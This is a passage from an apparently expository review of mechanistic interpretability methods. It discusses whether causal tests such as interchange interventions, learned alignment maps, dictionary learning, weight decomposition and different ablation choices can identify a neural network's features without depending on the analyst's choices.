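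The non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to show some skill at the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the largest map gave a near-perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Rotations scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's performance more closely. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. Since a random network doesn't solve it, the map must be largely responsible for producing the right name after a swap.

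Testing on new names did separate the random model from the trained one. In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the team tested on names that were absent from training, they could no longer find a working map for the random model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well. So the map for the random model had apparently learned something about particular names.

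That is a strong reason to demand such tests, but they only partly solve the problem. The results on the three pairs also came from swaps that were not used to train the maps, and the wrong algorithm still passed. Generalisation can therefore show that a map has not just memorised its training data without showing that the network uses the algorithm. The outcome also depends on what is new in the test. The random model passes on new sentences with old names but fails on new names, so an analyst who ran only the first check would have reported a perfect alignment with it.

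Failed alignments are also hard to interpret. Of five copies of the 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed, one had learned the task but aligned poorly even with the complex map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they trained the map badly.

### Too many explanations without powerful maps

Banning non-linear maps would not fully answer these objections. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found a similar excess of explanations with no learned map. They used networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test each one.

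Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR. They tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 different circuits that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Then they asked what the neurons in each circuit might stand for. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for input 00, 1 for inputs 01 and 10, and 2 for input 11. If we count activations above 0.5 as true, the neuron computes "p or q". If we count only activations above 1.5 as true, it computes "p and q". Both readings are allowed as long as the later neurons also have readings that fit. The circuits allowed 45,543 complete interpretations in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

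That number comes from a fairly lenient standard, because a circuit only has to work in isolation and an interpretation only has to fit the activations. The team's other search is more relevant to causal definitions of features because it used interchange interventions. The team counted 56 ways to write XOR with a few simple logic gates, picked two as candidate algorithms, and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate variables. Excluding mappings nested inside larger ones, they found 159 with an IIA of exactly 1, including some for each algorithm. So neither the algorithm nor its location was unique, even though the search only allowed variables to be stored in whole neurons.

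Part of the reason may be that such a small task allows few tests. Four inputs make only twelve pairs of different inputs to swap between, and each swap has only two possible outcomes. The number of possible groupings and thresholds is large, so some of them would probably pass by luck.

Méloux and colleagues have evidence on whether larger networks and richer tasks reduce this problem. Larger networks made it worse. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing, but they undercount circuits because the team skipped any that kept more than 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

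When they trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute several logic gates at once, both counts fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, and then levelled off. A network with many tasks presumably has less spare capacity for a second explanation to fit. A language model has vastly more tasks but also vastly more neurons, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

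The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They gave its final part only three neurons per layer so that they could search it, and they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what this part does. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so if the whole network has one working circuit of this kind, it has at least 3,209.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of a chosen group of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families, using questions in ordinary English. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is encouraging for people who study behaviours that a model performs reliably, though the search did not cover neurons outside the chosen group.

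Some of the 159 mappings may reflect real redundancy in the network. If it has two parallel pathways and either is enough to produce the answer, a circuit with only the first will pass, and so will a circuit with only the second. Both circuits are real, but it is a mistake to call either one *the* circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this among the field's common gaps between claims and evidence, in which researchers find a circuit that works and then write as though they had shown that it is the only one. A related problem, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), is that agreement between a network and an algorithm under matched interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each variable is.

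But parallel pathways can't fully explain why several algorithms pass the test. Two different algorithms for XOR imply different intermediate steps in the network, and if the same few neurons support both, the test doesn't show which steps the network computes.

### Restricting the maps

Sutter and colleagues suggest deciding case by case which maps to allow. If an analyst has reason to think that the network stores a variable along directions, they should allow only linear maps. Otherwise, they have to trade accuracy against the complexity of the map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers argued for years about how complex a probe should be without settling the question.

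This replaces a free choice of map with an assumption about how networks store information, which could at least be true or false. The assumption has some support, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and so can immediately use whatever lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this easy access as a partial motive for linear maps. They knew of no case in which a pre-trained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But they describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by giving each symbol a direction and each position an order of magnitude. One line can then hold the same symbol at two positions, and a rotation can't separate the two.

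It is also unclear how to check the assumption without relying on it. The obvious way to find out whether a variable has a linear encoding is to see whether a linear map passes the causal test, but whether to trust that test is the original question. In the Pythia experiments, the scores for rotations followed the model's skill. This seems to favour linear encoding, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Allowing only linear maps also doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even rotations can fit spurious features, and the 159 mappings used only whole neurons.

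The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims should state their assumptions, including the assumption that an alignment holds up under intervention. Readers would then know which choice the analyst made, but the claim would still depend on that choice.

### Accepting the theorem

In a section titled "Triviality Revisited", Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept the result. They regard it as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's argument, but they don't think it refutes their account of implementation. The theorem even guarantees the control and the answers to what-if questions that they expect from a causal explanation. For any algorithm that solves the task and fits in the network, some set of operations on the network works just as changes to the algorithm's variables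 would, and each variable can change while the others stay fixed.

They compare the theorem to older results that people have generally welcomed, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. Such results let us infer something about a system's insides from its success, and they too leave the complexity of the mapping unspecified. One could even read the theorem's proof as a method for controlling a network through any algorithm we choose.

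The four-input example suggests that this control is less useful than it sounds. To "set X to 1", the analyst looks up the output the algorithm requires and puts the layer into some state that leads to it. She could do the same without the algorithm. The map adds nothing she didn't already know, and it is no help with an input she left out when building it.

Geiger and colleagues would probably agree, because they think a true claim about implementation may not explain much unless it also helps predict what the network does in new situations. They consider two other ways to restrict which maps are allowed: requiring the parts to be "natural", or starting from an independent theory of what internal states represent. They note that both would need support from outside their view of causal explanation.

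They also remark that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn, even with reversible networks of many layers. That is true for the algorithm that stores the identity of w, but learning went well for most of the others, sometimes even in networks with random weights. So the difficulty of learning a map won't rule out unwanted algorithms in general, and the analyst has to rely on prediction to do that. She then has to say which new inputs an explanation should cover instead of which maps are allowed, and the experiment with new names shows how much can depend on that choice.

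### Preferring the simplest explanation

Méloux and colleagues doubt that we can choose among the many explanations that pass by keeping the simplest. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one candidate, and they question whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

Which of two formulas is simpler can also depend on which gates the analyst counts as basic, even when the network stays the same. For example, we can write XOR as "p or q, and not both p and q", or as "p and not q, or q and not p". With "and", "or" and "not" as the basic gates, the first formula takes four gates and the second takes five. If we also count "a and not b" as a single gate, both formulas take three.

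Geiger and colleagues give a better reason to favor simplicity. They cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions, so a short algorithm may be more likely to be the one the network found. Simplicity is then a fallible clue about how training works, and researchers could check it against networks whose algorithm they already know. Favoring simplicity is then no longer only a matter of taste, though someone still has to choose the language in which the algorithm's length is measured.

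### Adding interventions, or dropping the algorithm

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats both sets of findings as one statistical problem, in which the data do not determine the answer, and suggests asking a question that the data can answer. When there are two parallel pathways, adding interventions on single components is enough. An explanation that mentions only the first pathway implies that removing it will end the behaviour. That explanation fails because the second pathway keeps the behaviour going. Méloux and colleagues similarly propose that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and justify each component it leaves out.

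This reply comes closest to removing a choice, because a rule to test every component leaves less to the analyst's judgement than a hand-picked set of swaps. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* claims uniqueness only for that case, and an analyst who tests every component must still decide what to replace each one with.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models solve a task in the same way without specifying a candidate algorithm. For each model, they create variants by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then measure how well a linear transformation turns one model's internal states into another's. The pair scores near 1 if a model is no closer to its own variants than to the other model, and 0 if its own variants are always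 closer.

They tried this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The four that sort the list scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, and 0.01 when compared with the two that count. On the task with the drink, pairs of models from the same family, GPT-2 or Pythia, scored 0.73 or more on average, while pairs from different families scored 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

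Sun and Toneva's method does not need a candidate algorithm, the choice that worries critics most. But they still fix a task and a level of abstraction, and they need to know beforehand which components belong to the circuit. Their similarity measure also reintroduces the assumption that linear relations are the ones that matter. Finding that two models work alike does not tell us which features either of them has.

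### Doing without uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the pragmatic view that we may not need a single right explanation. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities but give identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, if an explanation of a network lets us predict and control it, it may not matter that another would work as well. The explanation then still depends on the analyst's choices, which she defends by saying what she wants the explanation for.

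The comparison with mechanics works only if the rival explanations agree wherever it matters. In the XOR network they agree about the output, since there are only four inputs and every explanation gets them right, but a language model will receive inputs that no one tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists the pragmatic view as an alternative to its own, and replies that success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real aim. For example, a researcher who edits a model's birth-year variable wants the edit to work for people who were not in her prompts. If two variables both score 100% on those prompts but only one works for other people, even a pragmatist needs to know which one.

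## Proposals for a causal criterion that needs no chosen task

If features exist only relative to a task, researchers have to start again with every new question. Suppose a team uses prompts about the decade of a person's birth to find the variable where a language model stores the birth year. They then want to know how the model estimates someone's age and whether it gives older people different advice. They would like to reuse the variable, but their test validated it only for the original question. A list of the network's own features would help with all three questions.

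*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two approaches. A researcher can start from a concept and look for the part of the network that matches it, as DAS does, or first divide the network into parts and then work out what each part does. People who prefer the second approach hope that the network has natural divisions that don't depend on what anyone wants to know.

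The best argument for these proposals is that a network may use concepts nobody would have thought to test. Few people would have guessed, for example, that the modular addition network multiplies sines and cosines. Other networks predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people can't do unaided, so it is hard to see how anyone would come up with a candidate algorithm to test.

At least five kinds of proposal are meant to work without a chosen task. Each removes some, but not all, of the analyst's choices.

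### All the text and the whole output

The simplest idea is to replace the task with everything the network does. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) call a feature functionally important if it helps explain the network's behaviour on its training distribution. They look for these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary.

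Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder to copy the activations, by minimising

‖a − â‖² + φ · Σ|fᵢ|

where a is the original activation vector, â is the rebuilt one, fᵢ is the strength of the i-th direction, and φ sets the penalty for using many directions. The trouble is that a direction can vary a lot, and so help with copying, without affecting what the network does. Braun and colleagues therefore put â back into the network, let the run finish, and minimise

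KL(ŷ, y) + φ · Σ|fᵢ|

where y and ŷ are the probabilities the network gives every possible next token with the original and the rebuilt activations, and KL measures how far apart they are. They also tried adding a penalty for disturbing the activations of later layers. In GPT-2 small, they compared three dictionaries that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| What the dictionary has to match | Directions active per token | Directions in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
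|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

A dictionary trained to match only the network's output uses less than half as many directions per token as an ordinary dictionary, so much of an ordinary dictionary seems to describe the data rather than the computation. But when Braun and colleagues retrained the output-matching dictionary from a different random start, they got quite different features. Many sets of directions can apparently produce the same output by different routes through the later layers. The features became stable again only when the dictionary also had to match the activations in those layers. So even the full output on a large body of text does not determine the features, much as the XOR networks' output did not determine a unique circuit.

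The analyst no longer has to choose a behaviour, an algorithm or pairs of prompts, but still chooses the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the text. The text matters because common material dominates the average, so a feature that the network needs once in a million tokens hardly affects it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a finding that ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

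### Dividing the weights, or following their sensitivity

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another, and train a second network to predict which pieces the model needs at each token. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should then barely change the output. This requirement rules out inventing one piece for each training example, which would reproduce every output but amount to a lookup table. The method's predecessor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tested random combinations of removals, while the new method also searches for the most damaging ones. In a model with 67 million parameters, the new method found 9,972 pieces in use, of which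 the model needed about 205 at a typical token. The analyst names no task or algorithm and doesn't have to pick a replacement for any activation, but she supplies the text, a measure of change in the output, and penalties that favour few and rarely used pieces. She also decides how thoroughly to search for damaging combinations. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest considering which ablations people will realistically want to perform, so how thorough the search should be depends on the purpose of the analysis.

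Other methods choose activation directions by how strongly later layers respond to them. They use the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how much each later value changes when an earlier one changes slightly. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, discard directions along which the activations hardly vary or to which the next layer hardly responds, then use the Jacobian to choose axes for the rest. This isolated relevant features in a modular addition network and a small image classifier, but brought no substantial gain in language models. A derivative needs no replacement value, because it describes small changes around the value the network already has. But it can differ between inputs, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that the few directions to which later layers are most sensitive depend on the context. The analyst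 therefore has to average over some set of inputs. The Jacobian lens, a recent tool from Anthropic, averages over prompts and token positions, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that it favours directions whose small changes grow from layer to layer and have consistent effects across contexts. Such an average could easily miss a direction that matters greatly in only a few contexts.

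### Learning the variables without naming them

The methods above find parts but no algorithm that connects them. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level algorithm itself from low-level measurements, without anyone proposing it. They assume that the low-level variables, such as neurons, influence one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. Write Q(i,k) = 1 if neuron i feeds factor k, and R(j,k) = 1 if factor k drives neuron j. Neuron i then influences neuron j exactly when

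Q(i,k) = 1 and R(j,k) = 1 for at least one factor k

For example, suppose neurons 1 to 3 belong to an early layer and neurons 4 to 6 to a later one, and we have found out which influence which:

| | Influences 4 | Influences 5 | Influences 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Neuron 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Neuron 3 | no | yes | yes |

Neuron 2 influences every neuron that neuron 1 or neuron 3 influences, so it could feed two factors. Neurons 1 and 3 have the smallest patterns, which show that one factor drives neurons 4 and 5 and the other drives neurons 5 and 6. The columns show which neurons feed each factor. Neuron 4 depends only on neurons 1 and 2, so these feed the factor that drives it, while neurons 2 and 3 feed the other. We have recovered two variables and their places in the network without saying what either represents.

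This works because each factor has at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that only that factor drives. Saulus and colleagues call these neurons anchors and prove that if every factor has both kinds, the table of influences allows only one division into factors, apart from the order of the factors. The assumption seems milder than it may sound, since most neurons can still take part in several factors. The analyst doesn't need to know which neurons are the anchors.

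They also prove that, if the system really has this structure, the model made of the factors alone is a causal abstraction of it. Setting a neuron by hand has the same effect as making a matching change to the rules of the factors that neuron feeds. The meaning of the factors' values is less certain. If we recode a factor reversibly and adjust the rules that read it, every neuron behaves as before, so no experiment on the neurons can reveal the original code. For example, no such experiment can distinguish a factor that holds a birth year from one that holds the year's cube, or one that holds the years in a scrambled order. If each factor is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed it, only its scale and starting point remain ambiguous.

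Saulus and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated systems built to satisfy the assumptions, with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. They matched each learned factor with a true one and averaged the correlations, so 1 would mean perfect recovery. The average was 0.83 over 13 settings in which the rules into or out of the factors were linear. However, even random mixtures of the true factors score high on this measure. In the six settings with a comparison, they scored between 0.64 and 0.70, while the learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93. When all the rules were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63. In that case, the theory guarantees recovery only up to an invertible change of each factor. A score that also detects curved relationships gave 0.79 with 64 variables and 0.70 with 16.

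They also trained five small networks to judge whether a number below a million is divisible by 6, and tried the method on them. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3. The method learned three factors from the activations of 96 neurons, one of which had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Dependence on irrelevant properties, such as divisibility by 7, was close to zero.

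Those controls are weak, though, because divisibility by 7 has almost nothing to do with the answer. A variable that held only the final answer would pass the same comparison, since it would correlate at about 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and about 0.63 with divisibility by 3. The factor for divisibility by 2 scored clearly above 0.45, but the one for divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32, well below 0.63, so there is little sign that the method found that variable. Saulus and colleagues point out that low agreement might also mean that the network uses some other strategy. They leave testing whether changes to the learned factors change the output as they should to future work.

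The analyst no longer proposes an algorithm, but she must specify the number of factors, and the theory assumes that her number is correct. In the simulations, the method also learned partly from data in which some variables had been set by hand. She must also decide how sparse the connections should be. In a fully connected layer, almost every weight is nonzero, so nearly every neuron influences every neuron in the next layer at least slightly. A table like the one above therefore has informative gaps only after someone decides which influences to ignore.

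### Which re-descriptions are harmless

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026) gives a theorem on whether a factor's causal meaning is affected if learning does not determine how each factor is encoded. The theorem covers variables that may each occupy several coordinates. It assumes that the network state is divided into blocks and that each variable of the algorithm is computed from one block. A reversible change of description preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it recodes each block separately and then, at most, moves coordinates to new positions. The labels that match blocks to variables must move with the coordinates.

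When a change of coordinates mixes blocks, an ordinary intervention, which sets one coordinate to a fixed value, can become an operation that depends on another coordinate. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be two coordinates with values 0 or 1, each holding one variable of the algorithm. Suppose we re-describe the state as y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, but to set x₁ to 0 we now have to copy the value of y₂ into y₁. We also need both new coordinates to read the first variable.

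The ambiguity that remains in Saulus and colleagues' theorem is of the harmless kind, which is partly good news for unsupervised methods. It also suggests that whole blocks are better units of intervention than the coordinates inside them. In a synthetic test, ten networks learned to compress the same data, and four did so accurately enough to use. Edits to a block in a reference network carried over to all four with normalised errors of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference network itself.

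However, the theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given. It shows which re-descriptions are safe once we know where one variable ends and the next begins, but someone looking for the network's own features is still trying to find those boundaries. The guarantee also concerns all abstractions on the blocks at once, so a change that mixes blocks may still happen to preserve the particular abstraction we care about.

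### Passing across many tasks

A less ambitious approach repeats the ordinary causal test across tasks and accepts only variables that pass for many of them. This may help, because small networks that computed several logic gates had fewer competing explanations than those that computed one. Repeating a test on varied inputs can also separate connections that recur from those the search found by chance. Bayat Makou (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed, but the connections found for most groups of inputs recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

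Repeating the test across tasks requires someone to supply the tasks. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the components found for one task in isolation on each of the other tasks, but the researchers wrote the list of tasks themselves. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a task as a concept that people define and then make concrete with a dataset. If so, using a list of tasks involves many human choices instead of one.

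Whether a variable counts as a feature can depend on how the list divides behaviour into tasks. Imagine ten tasks, two of which involve repeated names. A variable that tracks repeated names passes in 2 of 10, or 20%. If the researcher splits one of those two tasks into eight versions, for stories, letters, news reports and so on, the same variable passes in 9 of 17, or 53%. If a feature must pass in most tasks, the variable now counts as one, although the network hasn't changed.

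It is no easier to choose how many of the tasks a feature must pass. If it must pass all of them, birth year fails whenever the list includes arithmetic. If one is enough, almost any direction will pass, because we can define a task around whatever it does. Researchers could avoid choosing the list by including every kind of text in proportion to how often it occurs, but this leads back to the proposal of Braun and colleagues, which depends on the text.

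### Can a causal criterion avoid every choice?

There is also a general argument that every causal criterion requires choices. An effect is a difference. Joshi and colleagues formalize a question about an intervention as a comparison between the output after the intervention and either the ordinary output or the output after a different intervention. Someone therefore has to choose which two values of the variable to compare.

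The comparison also affects what we find. If we copy activations from the prompt "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is", we can find the parts of the network that decide between Rome and Paris. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that we can't find the parts that make the answer a city, because both prompts call for a city. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and differ noticeably only near a magnet.

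A causal criterion could consider every possible pair of a variable's values instead of choosing one pair. The network's weights determine the complete function from those values to the outputs, but we still need a rule for deciding from that function whether the variable is a feature. If one pair with different outputs is enough, nearly every direction counts as a feature. If every pair must give different outputs, hardly any direction does, since many small changes don't affect the outputs. A rule in between has to count some pairs more than others, and the obvious way is to weight them by how often the values occur.

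If the replacement value in an ablation is a mean, a value from a random input or the fitted constant of optimal ablation, it depends on which inputs we use. Zero is the same for all inputs, but the effect of replacing an activation with zero depends on how we write the network down.

Suppose a later neuron receives 2h + 1, where h is an activation that averages 3 over some set of inputs. We can store h′ = h + 5 instead and change the later formula to 2h′ − 9, and the neuron receives exactly what it did before:

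| | Original network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| Stored activation | h | h′ = h + 5 |
| What the later neuron receives | 2h + 1 | 2h′ − 9 |
| Result of setting the activation to zero | 1 | −9 |
| Result of setting the activation to its mean | 7 | 7 |

Unlike zero, the mean gives the same result in two networks that compute the same function, but it requires a set of inputs, which zero does not.

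A similar problem affects sensitivity. If a later neuron receives 3u + v, it is more sensitive to u than to v. If we store v′ = v/10 instead of v, the neuron receives 3u + 10v′ and is more sensitive to v′ than to u. To compare the two fairly, we need to know how much each normally varies. *The Local Interaction Basis* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. This makes the method less dependent on the coordinates, but its results then depend on the dataset used to measure the variation.

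A criterion that used only the weights might avoid parts of this argument, since it needn't mention a behaviour or an algorithm. It could also rule out some directions as causally relevant without any further choice. If all the later weights that read from a direction cancel exactly, no change along that direction can affect the output, whatever the input, the coordinates or the values compared. But trained networks rarely have exact cancellations, and calling an effect "nearly zero" again requires a scale.

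The problem of coordinates may also be less serious than the examples suggest. An architecture without bias terms can't include the −9 in the rewritten network, so there is more reason to treat zero as special there. Neurons with non-linear activation functions don't allow arbitrary rotations either. One can also reply that features belong to the network with its actual weights rather than to the function it computes. That position is consistent, but it implies that two networks that behave identically on every input may have different features, even if one is a trivial rewriting of the other.

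Dividing the weights still requires a comparison. When Bushnaq and colleagues remove a piece of a weight matrix, they compare the network before and after the removal. In the table above, deleting the weight 2 has the same result as setting the activation to zero, so it leaves 1 in the original network and −9 in the rewritten one. The method always uses the same baseline, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one.

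A researcher who treats all possible inputs as equally likely is still choosing how to weight them. For a language model, nearly all of these inputs would be random strings of tokens, so the resulting features would be those that the model uses on gibberish.

### Four kinds of independence

"Task-independent" can thus refer to four kinds of independence, which a method may achieve separately. A criterion is independent of a task if researchers don't have to choose a behaviour, and of a hypothesis if they don't have to specify the variables in advance. It is independent of a distribution if its result doesn't depend on a set of inputs, and of a baseline if researchers don't have to choose what replaces a value.

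| Proposal | Task | Hypothesis | Distribution | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the full output on all text | Yes | Mostly: assumes a few active directions | No | Mostly: training fits the dictionary's reference point |
| Divide the weights | Yes | Mostly: assumes simple, rarely used pieces | No | Fixed by the method: the piece's absence |
| Follow later layers' sensitivity | Yes | Mostly: assumes directions | No | Yes, for small changes only |
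| Learn unnamed variables | Yes, though the one test on networks used single-task networks | Partly: needs the number of factors and the form of the graph | No | Partly: needs no single replacement value, but the simulations used chosen interventions |
| Pass across many tasks | No: needs a list | No, if each test needs an algorithm | No | No |

The proposals are most successful at removing the dependence on a chosen task and hypothesis. This partly answers the charge of circularity, because a method that isn't given birth year as a hypothesis can't find it merely because the analyst named it. The remaining assumptions concern the general form of features, such as sparsity, and apply to every feature alike. They could be wrong, and they could produce tidy features where the network has none.

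All five proposals depend on a distribution of inputs. Their defenders can answer that the training distribution is set by the network's history, not by the analyst, and is much less arbitrary than a set of prompts written for an experiment. But a language model trained on general text and then on conversations has more than one training distribution, and users will give it inputs that resemble neither.

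This answer also implies, oddly, that two networks with identical weights could have different features because they had learned from different data. Cummins opposed a similar view, which ties the heart's function to the reason it is there. Defining features by the training data removes the need to choose a task, but the features then depend on that data as well as the network.

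## How the ablation value changes which components pass

Researchers can ablate a component by setting its activation to zero, to a mean or to its value from another input. These replacements remove different things, so a component may pass with one and fail with another even if the task, the inputs and the threshold stay the same.

### What each replacement removes

Setting a variable to zero removes everything it carries, including anything that never changes. Replacing it with its mean over some reference inputs removes only what varies among those inputs. If a component contributes the same amount on all of them, the mean equals that amount, so the ablation changes nothing. Resampling also leaves constants in place, but it replaces the variable's value with its actual value on a different input.

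With a paired altered input, the researcher writes a second version of each input, changed in one respect, such as which names appear, and copies the component's value from that version. This removes only what differs within the pair, so everything the two inputs share stays, even if it varies a lot from one pair to the next.

Suppose a tiny network's output is

a₁ + a₂² + a₃

where a₁ is always 5, and a₂ and a₃ are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance. We replace one variable at a time and measure the squared difference from the intact network's output, averaged over all inputs. If the replacement is a constant c, the errors are

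- for a₁: (c − 5)²
- for a₂: (c² − 1)²
- for a₃: c² + 1

Ablation can replace a variable with a constant c, such as zero or the variable's mean. The best constant is the c that gives the smallest error. Resampling instead replaces the variable with values it actually takes and averages the error over them.

| Ablation value | Error for a₁ | Error for a₂ | Error for a₃ | What passes at a threshold of 0.5 |
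|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25 | 1 | 1 | a₁, a₂ and a₃ |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 | a₂ and a₃ |
| Resampling | 0 | 0 | 2 | a₃ |
| Best constant | 0 | 0 | 1 | a₃ |

The output would be wrong without the 5 that a₁ supplies, but a₁ carries no information about the input, so only zero ablation detects it. The network squares a₂, so its sign never affects the output. Mean ablation replaces a₂ with 0, a value it never takes, and this replacement causes all of the error. a₃ passes under all four methods, but resampling doubles its error, because half the time the resampled value has the wrong sign and the output is off by 2.

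Agreeing on a threshold wouldn't fix this. At a threshold of 1.5, only a₁ passes under zero ablation, only a₃ passes under resampling, and nothing passes under the other two methods. With paired inputs, the results depend on how the inputs are paired. If the two inputs in each pair differ only in the sign of a₃, a₃ has an error of 4 and the other components have none. If they differ only in the sign of a₂, nothing passes.

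Whether a variable is constant also depends on the reference inputs. If a₁ were 3 on half of them and 7 on the other half, its mean would still be 5, but its error would rise to 4 under mean ablation and 8 under resampling. In a language model, a component that records that the text is in English will be constant, as a₁ is, if all the reference prompts are in English.

### A connection that matters only under zero ablation

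*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows the same disagreement in a transformer whose workings are known exactly. The paper studies small networks made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. One program reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's.

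In the compiled network, one connection runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses it only to get each token's position. The third token is third in any string, so resampling from another string preserves this information, and the connection doesn't need to be in the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Mean ablation gives the same result as resampling if researchers take the mean separately at each position, but a single mean over all positions would erase the information.

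An earlier team had used this network to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. They treated the circuit needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but all three methods used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods so that all three worked on connections, and treated the circuit needed under resampling as correct instead. All three methods then recovered it perfectly. So at least part of the methods' apparent weakness came from a mismatch between two definitions of the correct circuit.

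They also went back to the circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had left their circuit running, ablated everything else in GPT-2 small, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the procedure:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the percentage recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
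| Resample from the three-name sentences instead of averaging over them | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token, not just where the circuit leaves a component out | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Substantially higher |

Only two of these changes concern the ablation value, but all of them change a number that readers would naturally take as a property of the circuit. The order of averaging matters because the ratio of two averages generally differs from the average of the ratios. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% by the ratio of averages. But the ratios for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

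Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that if the hypothesis is about particular connections at particular tokens, the test should ablate connections and distinguish between tokens. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis was of this kind. When tested this way, their circuit had a median score well above 100%, which means it failed to match the full model because it favoured the right name more strongly.

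The choice between zero and mean ablation depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". They also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, so those studies may have been explaining slightly different things.

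### Deleting information without adding any

The same year, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson argued in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that one ablation value is better justified than the others. They observe that replacing a component's value can harm the output in two ways. It can remove information that later layers need (deletion), or it can insert false information (spoofing). A spoofed value may look like the value for some other input, or it may conflict with the rest of the network's state in a way that never occurred in training.

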